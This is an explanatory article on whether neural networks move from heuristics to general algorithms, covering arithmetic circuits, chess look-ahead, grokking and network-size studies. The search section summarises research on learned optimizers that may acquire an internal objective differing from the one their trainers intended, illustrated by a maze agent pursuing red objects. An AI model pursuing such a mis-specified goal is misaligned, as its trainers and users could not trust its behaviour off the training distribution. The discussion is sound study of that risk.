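# Do Larger and Longer-Trained Neural Networks Replace Heuristics with General Algorithms?

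## Heuristics, algorithms and search: what the question asks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the program gives good answers to a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, so two networks can give the same answers by different internal methods. Their answers may then differ on inputs unlike the training examples. Researchers have therefore asked whether longer training and larger size lead networks to replace crude shortcuts with exact procedures. Some expect the result to be a single procedure for solving many kinds of problems.

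### One sum, three methods

Addition is a convenient first example because every sum has a known answer and researchers have found networks that add in very different ways.

The crudest method is memorisation, in which the network stores the answers to its training examples and returns them when those examples come up again, with no gain on unseen ones. Counting the possible sums can sometimes rule this out. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) studies small networks trained on sums of two five-digit numbers. There are 10^10 such sums, and the networks have around ten million parameters, too few to store every answer. But only about half a million pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, and a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) with billions of parameters could store the answers to all of them. Finding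 out whether it does requires examining its internal workings.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic, chiefly the eight-billion-parameter Llama3-8B. They gave it bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and traced which of its neurons, the small units that each output one number, affected the answer. One neuron responds strongly to any subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of answers in that range. Others respond to a single feature of one operand, for instance that the first number is even, and often pass a signal on to later neurons. Many neurons each raise the score of the correct answer, 158, a little, and together they make it the highest, though no single neuron computes it.

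A heuristic here is a rule that gives good answers on a limited range of inputs without computing the answer in general. Nikankin and colleagues use the term "bag of heuristics" for a large set of narrow rules whose combined effects produce the answer. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most influential neurons for each arithmetic operation to a recognisable rule. The models still make mistakes, even on numbers below 1,000, and this does not seem to be because they have too few rules. On average, the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but the matching neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. These models process a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which hides the digits that column addition works on, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model processing numbers digit by digit might behave differently.

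The remaining method is the one children learn. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) splits it into two jobs, adding the digits and carrying the one. The carrying is harder for a network that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit can depend on the last column. The networks of Quirke and colleagues get round this by labelling each column. A pair of digits that sums to 10 or more certainly produces a carry, a pair that sums to 8 or less certainly does not, and a pair that sums to 9 is uncertain, since a carry arriving from the right would tip it over. An uncertain column then takes its value from the column to its right. For 555 + 448:

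| Column | Digit sum | Carry, judged alone | Carry, once resolved | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | yes | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | yes | 0 |
| Ones | 5 + 8 = 13 | yes | yes | 3 |

The resolved carry out of the hundreds column gives the leading 1, so the answer is 1003. This is a general algorithm, a procedure inside the network that gives right answers on all inputs of a task, including unseen ones. "General" is relative to the task, so an exact procedure for six-digit sums may not work on seven-digit ones.

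An earlier addition network by Quirke and Barez, with only one layer, was right about 99% of the time using a heuristic. It checked for a carry only from the neighbouring column. It got 045 + 046 right, but for 555 + 446 it gave 0901 instead of 1001, because the carry has to pass through two columns that each sum to nine. High accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of a general algorithm. The rare inputs on which the heuristic and the algorithm give different answers are more informative. Quirke and colleagues added many long carries to the training data of their 46 later networks, and 29 of these made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions.

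Networks can also mix methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Quirke and colleagues describe as adding by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size.

### From look-ahead to general-purpose search

Chess, unlike addition, involves choosing between actions, and the contrast between heuristics and algorithms takes a different form there. A network might favour a knight fork, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, purely because of how the pieces stand on the board, which would be a heuristic. Or it might use look-ahead, representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program.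 They studied look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

A process is search if it compares several possible courses of action by their consequences and chooses among them. Evidence that a network looks ahead does not establish search, because the network might follow only one line of play. General-purpose search is a single search process that can be given different goals and problems. A chess network could compare dozens of lines on every move and still have no way to take in another goal, even a closely related one such as losing on purpose. Evidence of search in one game therefore does not establish that any part of the network could be applied to a different problem.

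Researchers also disagree about what counts as "search". The LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Johnswentworth rejects the picture of search as listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free hour, because time is scarce, and only then picks a shop near wherever they will be. If networks search this way, failing to find a list of complete plans inside one does not rule out search. Oliver Sourbut replies in a comment that the definition is too broad, since it could cover matrix inversion, which can be used to fit a line to data by a fixed formula without weighing alternatives. He would reserve the word for processes that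 generate proposals and evaluate them. His stricter usage is safer for interpreting experiments, because a network that turns problems into good plans might be applying a very good formula.

AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that searches has an objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might unintentionally produce an optimizer, and that its internal objective might differ from the one its trainers used. In their example,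 a network is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door is red during training. The network might acquire the objective of reaching red things. If it later met blue doors and red objects that were not doors, it would navigate skilfully to the red objects.

### Three claims that often travel together

The idea that networks outgrow their heuristics bundles three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

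One claim is that longer training replaces heuristics with a general algorithm within a single task. The best-known support for it is grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises long after the network has fitted the training examples. To test this claim, a researcher follows one network through its training.

Another claim is that larger networks make the change more readily. Testing it requires comparing networks of different sizes under the same training, which is easy to get wrong. The one-layer adder failed on long carries and the deeper ones mostly succeeded, but the deeper ones also trained on data full of long carries, so the difference cannot be attributed to depth alone. It is also not obvious in advance whether greater size should help or hinder the change, because extra parameters make room for both a more elaborate procedure and a bigger lookup table.

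The boldest claim is that algorithms for separate tasks merge into one search process. It could be false even if the other two are true. A very large, thoroughly trained network might have exact methods for addition, route-finding and chess that share little with one another. Shared components would not be enough to establish the claim either. Quirke and colleagues trained single networks to add and subtract, and found individual components that were used for both operations. But the two procedures are very similar, and neither compares possible actions, as a search process would.

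### Looking inside a network

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer's input is a row of tokens, which may be word fragments, numbers or, in Leela's case, the squares of a chessboard. The transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the row, then a block of neurons transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the lists. A forward pass is one run from input to output, with no written intermediate steps. Activations are the numbers computed during a forward pass. They depend on the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

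Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training examples. For the addition networks of Quirke and colleagues, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each correct output symbol, so it is zero when the network is fully confident in the right answers. A network can reach a low training loss by storing a table of answers as well as by learning an algorithm, so researchers also measure accuracy on unseen test examples. Many add weight decay, a training penalty on large parameter values, which people often describe as a preference for simple solutions. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter on johnswentworth's essay, objects that small parameter values are not the same as a short description. Lucius Bushnaq answers that the two may be nearly equivalent.

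Researchers can test whether a network's activations contain a given piece of information by training a probe, a small model that predicts the information from the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one on the chess network Leela, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead in 92% of their puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was right in 15%, so the first probe was relying on what Leela had learned rather than working out the moves itself.

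Even so, a good probe shows only that the information is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research. Later layers may never use the information the probe reads, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest. And a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the property itself from activations that do not represent it in any useful way. They advise treating probes as a source of hypotheses and testing these by intervening on the network.

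The standard intervention, activation patching, replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to measure how much that part matters. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on "226 − 68 =" and replaced its activations, one component at a time, with those from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 drops and that of 38 climbs, the replaced component carried information the answer depends on. Few attention heads had much effect, but the neuron blocks in the middle and late layers did. A probe could read the answer accurately only from about halfway through the layers. The two methods support each other here, with the probe indicating where the answer appears and patching indicating which parts affect the output.

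If removing a part of a network degrades a behaviour, that part is necessary for the behaviour. A stronger test is to disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. On one five-digit addition network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the output of the others with averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when a random set of 48 was kept. Results this strong are unusual. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because networks have redundant routes to the same output.

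### What becomes of the heuristics

When a network acquires a general algorithm, the algorithm may or may not replace the network's old heuristics. If it does, the heuristics no longer affect the output, which is what most people mean when they talk about a network "switching".

A general algorithm may also be built out of heuristics. A route-finding program that searches a maze can use straight-line distance to the exit to decide which paths to explore first. A program that only ever moved closer to the exit would get stuck at the first dead end, but the same rule saves the search much work. johnswentworth expects efficient general-purpose search to depend on such rules, some of which the search would generate itself. On that view, a network full of heuristics might be partway to performing search.

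A network may also use both heuristics and a general algorithm. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the chess network Leela looks ahead in every position, since even human players judge many positions without calculating, and they leave open how look-ahead and simple heuristics combine. Some networks that add numbers accurately still compute the old one-column carry, although the three-way label has made it redundant.

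All three outcomes can produce the same answers on a test, so researchers have to intervene on the network to tell them apart. If they disable the heuristics and nothing changes, the algorithm has probably replaced them. If the algorithm breaks down as well, it was using them. If accuracy falls on some kinds of input and holds on others, the heuristics and the algorithm were probably handling different inputs. Redundancy makes the first result especially hard to interpret, because a network can lose a part it normally uses and still reach the right answer by another route.

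## Longer training on small algorithmic tasks

The best evidence that longer training can replace memorisation with a general algorithm comes from networks that learn a single table of sums. These networks are small enough to train for a very long time and to test on every possible input. In a few cases, researchers have also worked out exactly how the trained network computes its answers.

### A delay of nearly a million steps

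In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers, each with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. One table covered division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round to 0 after 96, as a clock wraps round after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and nothing to show that 41 comes after 40. It could learn about 41 only from the equations that contained it.

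The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. On the other half it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of those entries right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking".

They set up that run to show how late accuracy on unseen examples can rise. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for a network to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, accuracy on the training examples and on the unseen ones tended to rise together, but the wait grew quickly as data was removed. For a table that combines reorderings of five objects, when 25 to 30% of the table was used for training, each percentage point removed lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%,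 so going from 30% to 25% makes the wait between five and eight times as long. Weight decay improved generalisation more than anything else they tried, and more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the alternatives.

A network can therefore reach a general solution through a sudden late rise in performance, but one with plenty of training examples may do so with no visible switch.

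### Adding by rotating

Power and colleagues noticed that some of their trained networks had arranged the numbers in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a network uses such a circle. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with weight decay, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,830. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The network soon fitted its training sums, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

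The network adds two numbers by adding angles. At a given frequency k, the number a sits on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. Its attention heads and neurons then combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

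Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A clock face gives a small worked case. With modulus 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 10, put 7 at 210° (cosine −0.866, sine −0.5) and 10 at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866). The identities give:

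cosine of the sum = (−0.866)(0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = −0.866

sine of the sum = (−0.5)(0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 0.5

The angle with that cosine and sine is 150°, or 5 o'clock, which is correct because 17 wraps round to 5. Candidate 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, opposite 5 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 14, each step is 44.6°, so eight steps make almost one full turn, and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other frequencies widen the gap. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

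Several interventions support this reading. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. This is a more demanding test than disabling components one at a time, because the formulas have to reproduce what the neurons compute.

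### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the output keeps everything except those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops depending on memorised answers. Training went through three phases:

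| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the training and test losses stayed flat while the network shifted smoothly from stored answers to rotation on the training sums. Test accuracy jumped during the cleanup phase, when the rotation circuit already existed and weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution. The sum of the squared parameters fell gently during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both. In this set-up, networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok.

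Here the general algorithm did replace the older method. However, the progress measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network, and the researchers could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come.

### Why training prefers the cheaper circuit

Memorised answers already give a nearly perfect training loss, so it is not obvious why training should ever abandon them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training with weight decay minimises:

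total loss = training loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared parameters)

The number α sets the strength of the weight decay. The training loss depends on how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others. With 113 possible answers, accuracy is 100% whether the right answer leads each of the others by 10 or by 15, but the loss falls from about 0.005 to about 0.00003. Bigger leads usually need bigger parameters, which increase the second term, so training settles where the two effects balance.

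Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memorising circuit needs a sum of squared parameters of 90 to give the right answer a logit lead of 10, while a generalising circuit needs only 40. Both circuits fit the training data equally well, but the generalising circuit's penalty is lower by 25α. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. The delay occurs because the generalising circuit takes longer to develop.

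To test whether these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated two lookup tables competing for influence over the output. One was right on every input and the other only on the training examples. Grokking appeared when the fully correct table was learned more slowly but needed smaller parameters to produce the same output. When it needed larger parameters than the other table, it never took over, and when it was learned just as fast, generalization was not delayed. In this simple model, the losing table sometimes vanished and sometimes kept a small share of the output, depending on how strongly outputs grew with parameter size, so the theory does not guarantee that the old method disappears completely.

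The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so it needs larger parameters as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already answers the new examples correctly, so its parameters can stay the same size. Memorising therefore needs smaller parameters than generalising when the training set is tiny, and larger ones once the set passes some critical size. Varma and colleagues measured this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that over 95% of the output came from the rotation method. The memorising networks needed larger parameters as the data grew, while the generalising ones did not. Results varied a lot between runs, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

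The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising them then takes smaller weights than the general algorithm does. Varma and colleagues tested this by training a network on all the sums and then continuing with only a subset. As they tried smaller subsets, accuracy on the removed sums dropped sharply from high to nearly zero. They called this "ungrokking". Its extent did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, which matches the theory, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but this network lost a perfect algorithm while training only on examples it had already seen.

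They also looked for intermediate cases near the critical size, where both circuits might survive. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with a delayed rise to partial accuracy, 83% in one example. The theory allows this "semi-grokking" but does not require it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that more runs would have generalised fully with further training. Near the critical size, a network might therefore favour the general solution but take impractically long to reach it.

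The account's largest gap is that it requires weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that training without weight decay still favors efficient circuits, only less strongly. This would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce.

### Rival explanations for the delay

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains delayed generalisation mainly by the overall size of the parameters, measured by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Networks generalise best within a certain range of norms. Above that range, many solutions fit the training data perfectly but do badly on unseen examples. A network that starts with large parameters quickly finds one of these solutions and then has almost no gradient to move it, so it generalises only after weight decay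 has shrunk its norm into the good range. If weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm exponentially from w₀ to w_c, a norm within that range, the delay is about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. In a toy problem with large starting parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it.

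They used this idea to produce grokking outside algorithmic tasks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting parameters. Test accuracy then rose long after the network had fitted its training images. Similar changes gave weaker delays on film reviews and on a property of molecules. Nobody has an exact rule for recognising a handwritten 7, so a delayed rise in accuracy is not by itself evidence that a network has found one. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no circuits to switch between.

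A related explanation is that grokking happens when a network moves from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, the network hardly changes its initial features (the properties of the input that it computes before choosing an answer) and fits the data as a linear model would, while in rich training it learns new features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy, its initial features are poorly suited to the task, and it has enough data to generalise eventually but not so much that test loss tracks training loss throughout. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes this formally as a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

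If this is right, researchers can remove the delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation and lists remedies, such as smaller starting parameters, a smaller output scale or larger target values. Kumar and colleagues had already shown that such changes eliminate the delay in several settings. Grokking is therefore a weaker general argument for long training, since a better-initialised network might reach the same solution quickly.

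Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, object that the lazy-to-rich account does not explain why these tasks cause lazy training, or why deeper networks often need weight decay to escape it. Their explanation involves rounding errors. To turn logits into probabilities, a computer adds up their exponentials. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, when the right answer's logit exceeds another by 17 or more, adding the smaller exponential to the larger leaves the total unchanged. If this is true for every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, and training on that example no longer raises the right answer's logit. Networks reach this point because, once they fit the training data, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to scale up all the logits without changing any answer.

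Two experiments by Prieto and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and networks that had been stuck at chance on modular addition then grokked without weight decay. In the second, they removed the part of each training update that only scales up the logits, and the networks generalised quickly without first overfitting. Rounding error might also explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when training on half of their table, while Nanda and colleagues did not when training on 30% of theirs. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with smaller training sets reach the rounding limit sooner, sometimes before they make any progress on unseen sums. However, the two earlier experiments also used different networks and tasks, so rounding error is only a plausible explanation for the difference.

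These results count against the simplest version of the weight-norm account, because the networks that grokked without weight decay did so while their weight norms rose substantially. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear. The circuit-efficiency account relies on a penalty that was absent from these runs, although the built-in preference proposed by Varma and colleagues might explain them. The account's distinctive success is predicting ungrokking, in which removing data undoes a solution already in place. That result concerns where training ends up rather than how long it takes. Explanations based only on a network's starting parameters or on rounding do not obviously predict it.

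Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, studied simplification across a whole network. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and used activation patching to see which attention heads mattered at different stages of training. Soon after the network had memorised its data, the influential heads were scattered through all the layers. By 100,000 steps they were concentrated in the first and last thirds, and skipping the heads in the middle third had almost no effect on accuracy. The estimated length of the shortest program that could generate the parameters also fell sharply as the network began to generalise. They conclude that simplification drives grokking, but these measurements show only that the two happen together.

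*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that spectral entropy also collapses around the time a network generalises. Interfering with the collapse delayed grokking but did not prevent it, and in some simpler networks the entropy collapsed without grokking. This kind of simplification is therefore not enough on its own to produce a general algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also present their 48-layer result as a sign that grokking extends to large language models, but they trained the network only on modular arithmetic, so the result is evidence only about that task.

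### Different algorithms for the same sums

Networks that generalise on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and shows that networks with a very similar design often learn another method, the Pizza, instead. Roughly, the Pizza method averages the two points on the circle where the Clock method adds their angles. In the earlier example, 7 and 10 are at 210° and 300°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 255°. For 1 + 4, which also makes 5, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 75°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and the network can work out the answer from that line. The method works less well when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and gives little information.

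Small changes to a network's width or attention strength switched it abruptly between the two methods. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, which looks a little like a bag of heuristics, although each copy works on the whole table.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these two algorithms are versions of one more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem states that a number within a known range can be identified from its remainders when divided by several suitable smaller numbers. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks favours answers spaced at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and together the groups strongly favour only one.

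The rotation method also appears in a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, gave the model images of two letters standing for numbers modulo 23 and trained it to draw the letter for their sum. The model grokked, and its internal activations matched the same trigonometric identities. This is good evidence that the solution is not limited to transformers choosing from a list of symbols, though Kim and colleagues leave open whether it extends beyond modular addition.

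### When longer training goes into reverse

Ungrokking needed a change in the data, but other reversals have happened without one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data for which two methods both gave correct predictions. In-context learning works out the answer from examples in the same input, while in-weights learning uses associations stored in the network's parameters. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to in-weights learning while the training loss continued to fall. This happened for a range of network sizes and datasets.

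In-context learning is the more flexible of the two, since it can use associations that did not appear in training, but longer training removed it. Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning disappeared without weight decay but stayed strong with it. They suggest that efficiency explains this result too, because weight decay favours the more general method once there is enough data.

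Very late in training, networks can also lose accuracy on unseen examples from the same task. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) report this effect, which they call "anti-grokking". After about ten million steps without weight decay on an unchanged training set, a network that had grokked lost its ability to generalise but still fit its training examples perfectly. Both papers find that a statistic of the network's parameters, α (unrelated to the weight-decay strength α above), tracks the initial improvement and the later collapse.

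*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that the experiment used a small network and 1,000 MNIST images, so an exact algorithm such as rotation may not decay in the same way. The experiment still shows that a test stopped after 50,000 steps, or even a million, might miss a later reversal, and that runs without weight decay need particular care.

### What small, closed tasks can settle

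Studies of modular addition, unlike most studies of larger systems, have shown a network replacing one method with another that researchers understand in detail. Nanda and colleagues could test every possible sum, identify the calculation and follow its development during training. Their evidence leaves little room to argue that the network still relied on memorised answers at the end. Ordinary training can therefore replace one internal method with another after performance on the training examples has stopped visibly improving.

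These networks, however, started by memorising. A heuristic may be harder to displace because it already gets some unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation requires two groups of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed. A network that learns a series of slightly better heuristics might never make a sharp switch or reach an exact algorithm.

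These tasks also have an exact rule and a finite table of examples, and the network in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues saw each training sum 40,000 times. The text used to train language models is very different, so separate evidence is needed on whether anything like grokking happens there, and on the effect of adding parameters. Even with a finite table, a network may not learn an exact rule. Power and colleagues trained networks on the short formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, using up to 95% of the table, and within the 100,000 steps allowed the networks only memorised the training examples.

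## Larger networks on small algorithmic tasks

Modular arithmetic is also well suited to testing the effect of network size, because researchers can keep the table of problems fixed and change only the network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number p. The networks' widths ranged from 10 to 1,000, where the width is the length of the list of numbers a network keeps for each token. For p = 113, that range runs from about 5,500 parameters to 32 million. Song and Ye trained each combination of width and prime on half of the table, with ten random seeds that changed both the starting parameters and which half was used.

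### A race between two solutions

Song and Ye propose that grokking depends on which a network learns faster, a memorised table or a general method. To test this, they needed to time memorisation on its own, so they used random labels, as Varma and colleagues had done.

Training on random labels also measures how much a network can store. Storing n answers, each picked at random from V symbols, takes n × log₂V bits. Song and Ye trained very narrow networks on larger and larger sets of random answers until the amount stored stopped growing, and found that each extra parameter added about 0.785 bits of capacity. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 problems and the vocabulary has 115 symbols (the numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so the answers take about 43,300 bits to store. By this estimate, a network needs roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Yet for several primes,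 including this one, the smallest networks that solved nearly all the training and unseen problems were slightly below that size. They apparently could not store every training answer and learned something more compact.

The memorisation timescale is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on random labels containing as many bits as the division answers. The generalisation timescale is the number it needs to reach 99% on unseen division problems. Memorisation time turned out to depend almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

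f = (bits in the answers) / (0.785 × number of parameters)

memorisation time ≈ 12.068 × e^(11.109 f) epochs

Two widths at p = 113 show how quickly this changes:

| | Width 64 | Width 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 146,112 | 1,543,752 |
| Share of capacity filled (f) | 0.378 | 0.036 |
| Epochs to memorise, from the formula | about 801 | about 18 |
| Epochs to memorise, average of two runs | 814 | 17 |

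The wider network has about ten times as many parameters and memorises nearly fifty times faster. The formula is a curve fitted to measurements, and it underestimates the training time when the answers fill half of the capacity. At width 56 it gives about 2,700 epochs, but two extended runs took 10,416 and 11,724. Most of Song and Ye's runs stopped at 5,000 epochs, and they left unfinished runs out of the averages, which makes slow cases look faster than they are.

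For a given prime, the networks behave in one of three ways, depending on their width. The narrowest do not learn the task in the time allowed. Somewhat wider ones generalise immediately, meaning that their accuracy on unseen problems reaches 98% by the time their accuracy on training problems reaches 99%. The widest memorise the training problems first and generalise afterwards. Both memorisation and generalisation get faster with width, but memorisation speeds up more and eventually becomes the faster of the two.

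Some networks in the middle regime have more than enough room to memorise the whole table, but they reach the general method first because it is quicker to learn. In this experiment, then, increasing the size introduces the memorising stage. The networks that went straight to a general solution were fairly small.

The delays were much shorter than in the classic grokking run of Power and colleagues, which lasted close to a million steps. At p = 107, the shortest delay among ten runs was zero epochs at width 62, one at width 64 and two at width 66. At p = 139 and width 220, the shortest delay was 12 epochs, or about 230 training steps, and 8 epochs in a repeat on different hardware. Song and Ye call grokking "consistent" when all ten runs have some delay, so a difference of one epoch can change how they classify a width.

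Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the race predicts almost exactly how the primes rank by the network size at which the memorising stage begins. The size at which the two timescales cross has a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking starts, but grokking typically starts in networks about a third smaller than the crossing point. At p = 113 and width 64, random labels took about 800 epochs to memorise, while Song and Ye's fitted law for generalisation gives about 175. These figures imply no delay, yet all ten runs had a delay of at least three epochs. Random labels may be harder to fit than real division problems, and Song and Ye note that equal amounts of information need not be equally difficult to learn. The result also depends on how they score training accuracy. They measured it with dropout on, which randomly switches off some of the network's signals, and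 measuring it with dropout off makes memorisation two to fourteen times faster.

### When the table is too large to memorise first

The number of problems in the table grows roughly as p², so memorising it takes longer for larger primes at any given network size. Song and Ye extended their two fitted laws to larger primes and found that the curves stop crossing at a critical prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). Beyond that point, no network of any size should consistently memorise first.

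They then trained networks with about 100,000 to 10 million parameters at p = 197 and p = 199. No width showed a delay in all ten runs at either prime. The cut-off is only approximate. Three widths at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191 still grokked consistently, and at p = 197 one width had a delay in eight of its ten runs. When Song and Ye measured the two timescales directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed at all six, although the fitted laws predicted no crossing. The evidence that the range of sizes that grok shrinks as the table grows is stronger than the evidence for a cut-off at 168.

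A further test kept the prime at p = 197 and varied how much of the table the networks trained on. Consistent grokking returned with less training data, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy on training and unseen examples tends to rise together when data is plentiful. Whether a network memorises first depends on its size relative to its training data, so the claim that larger networks memorise first holds only for a fixed amount of data.

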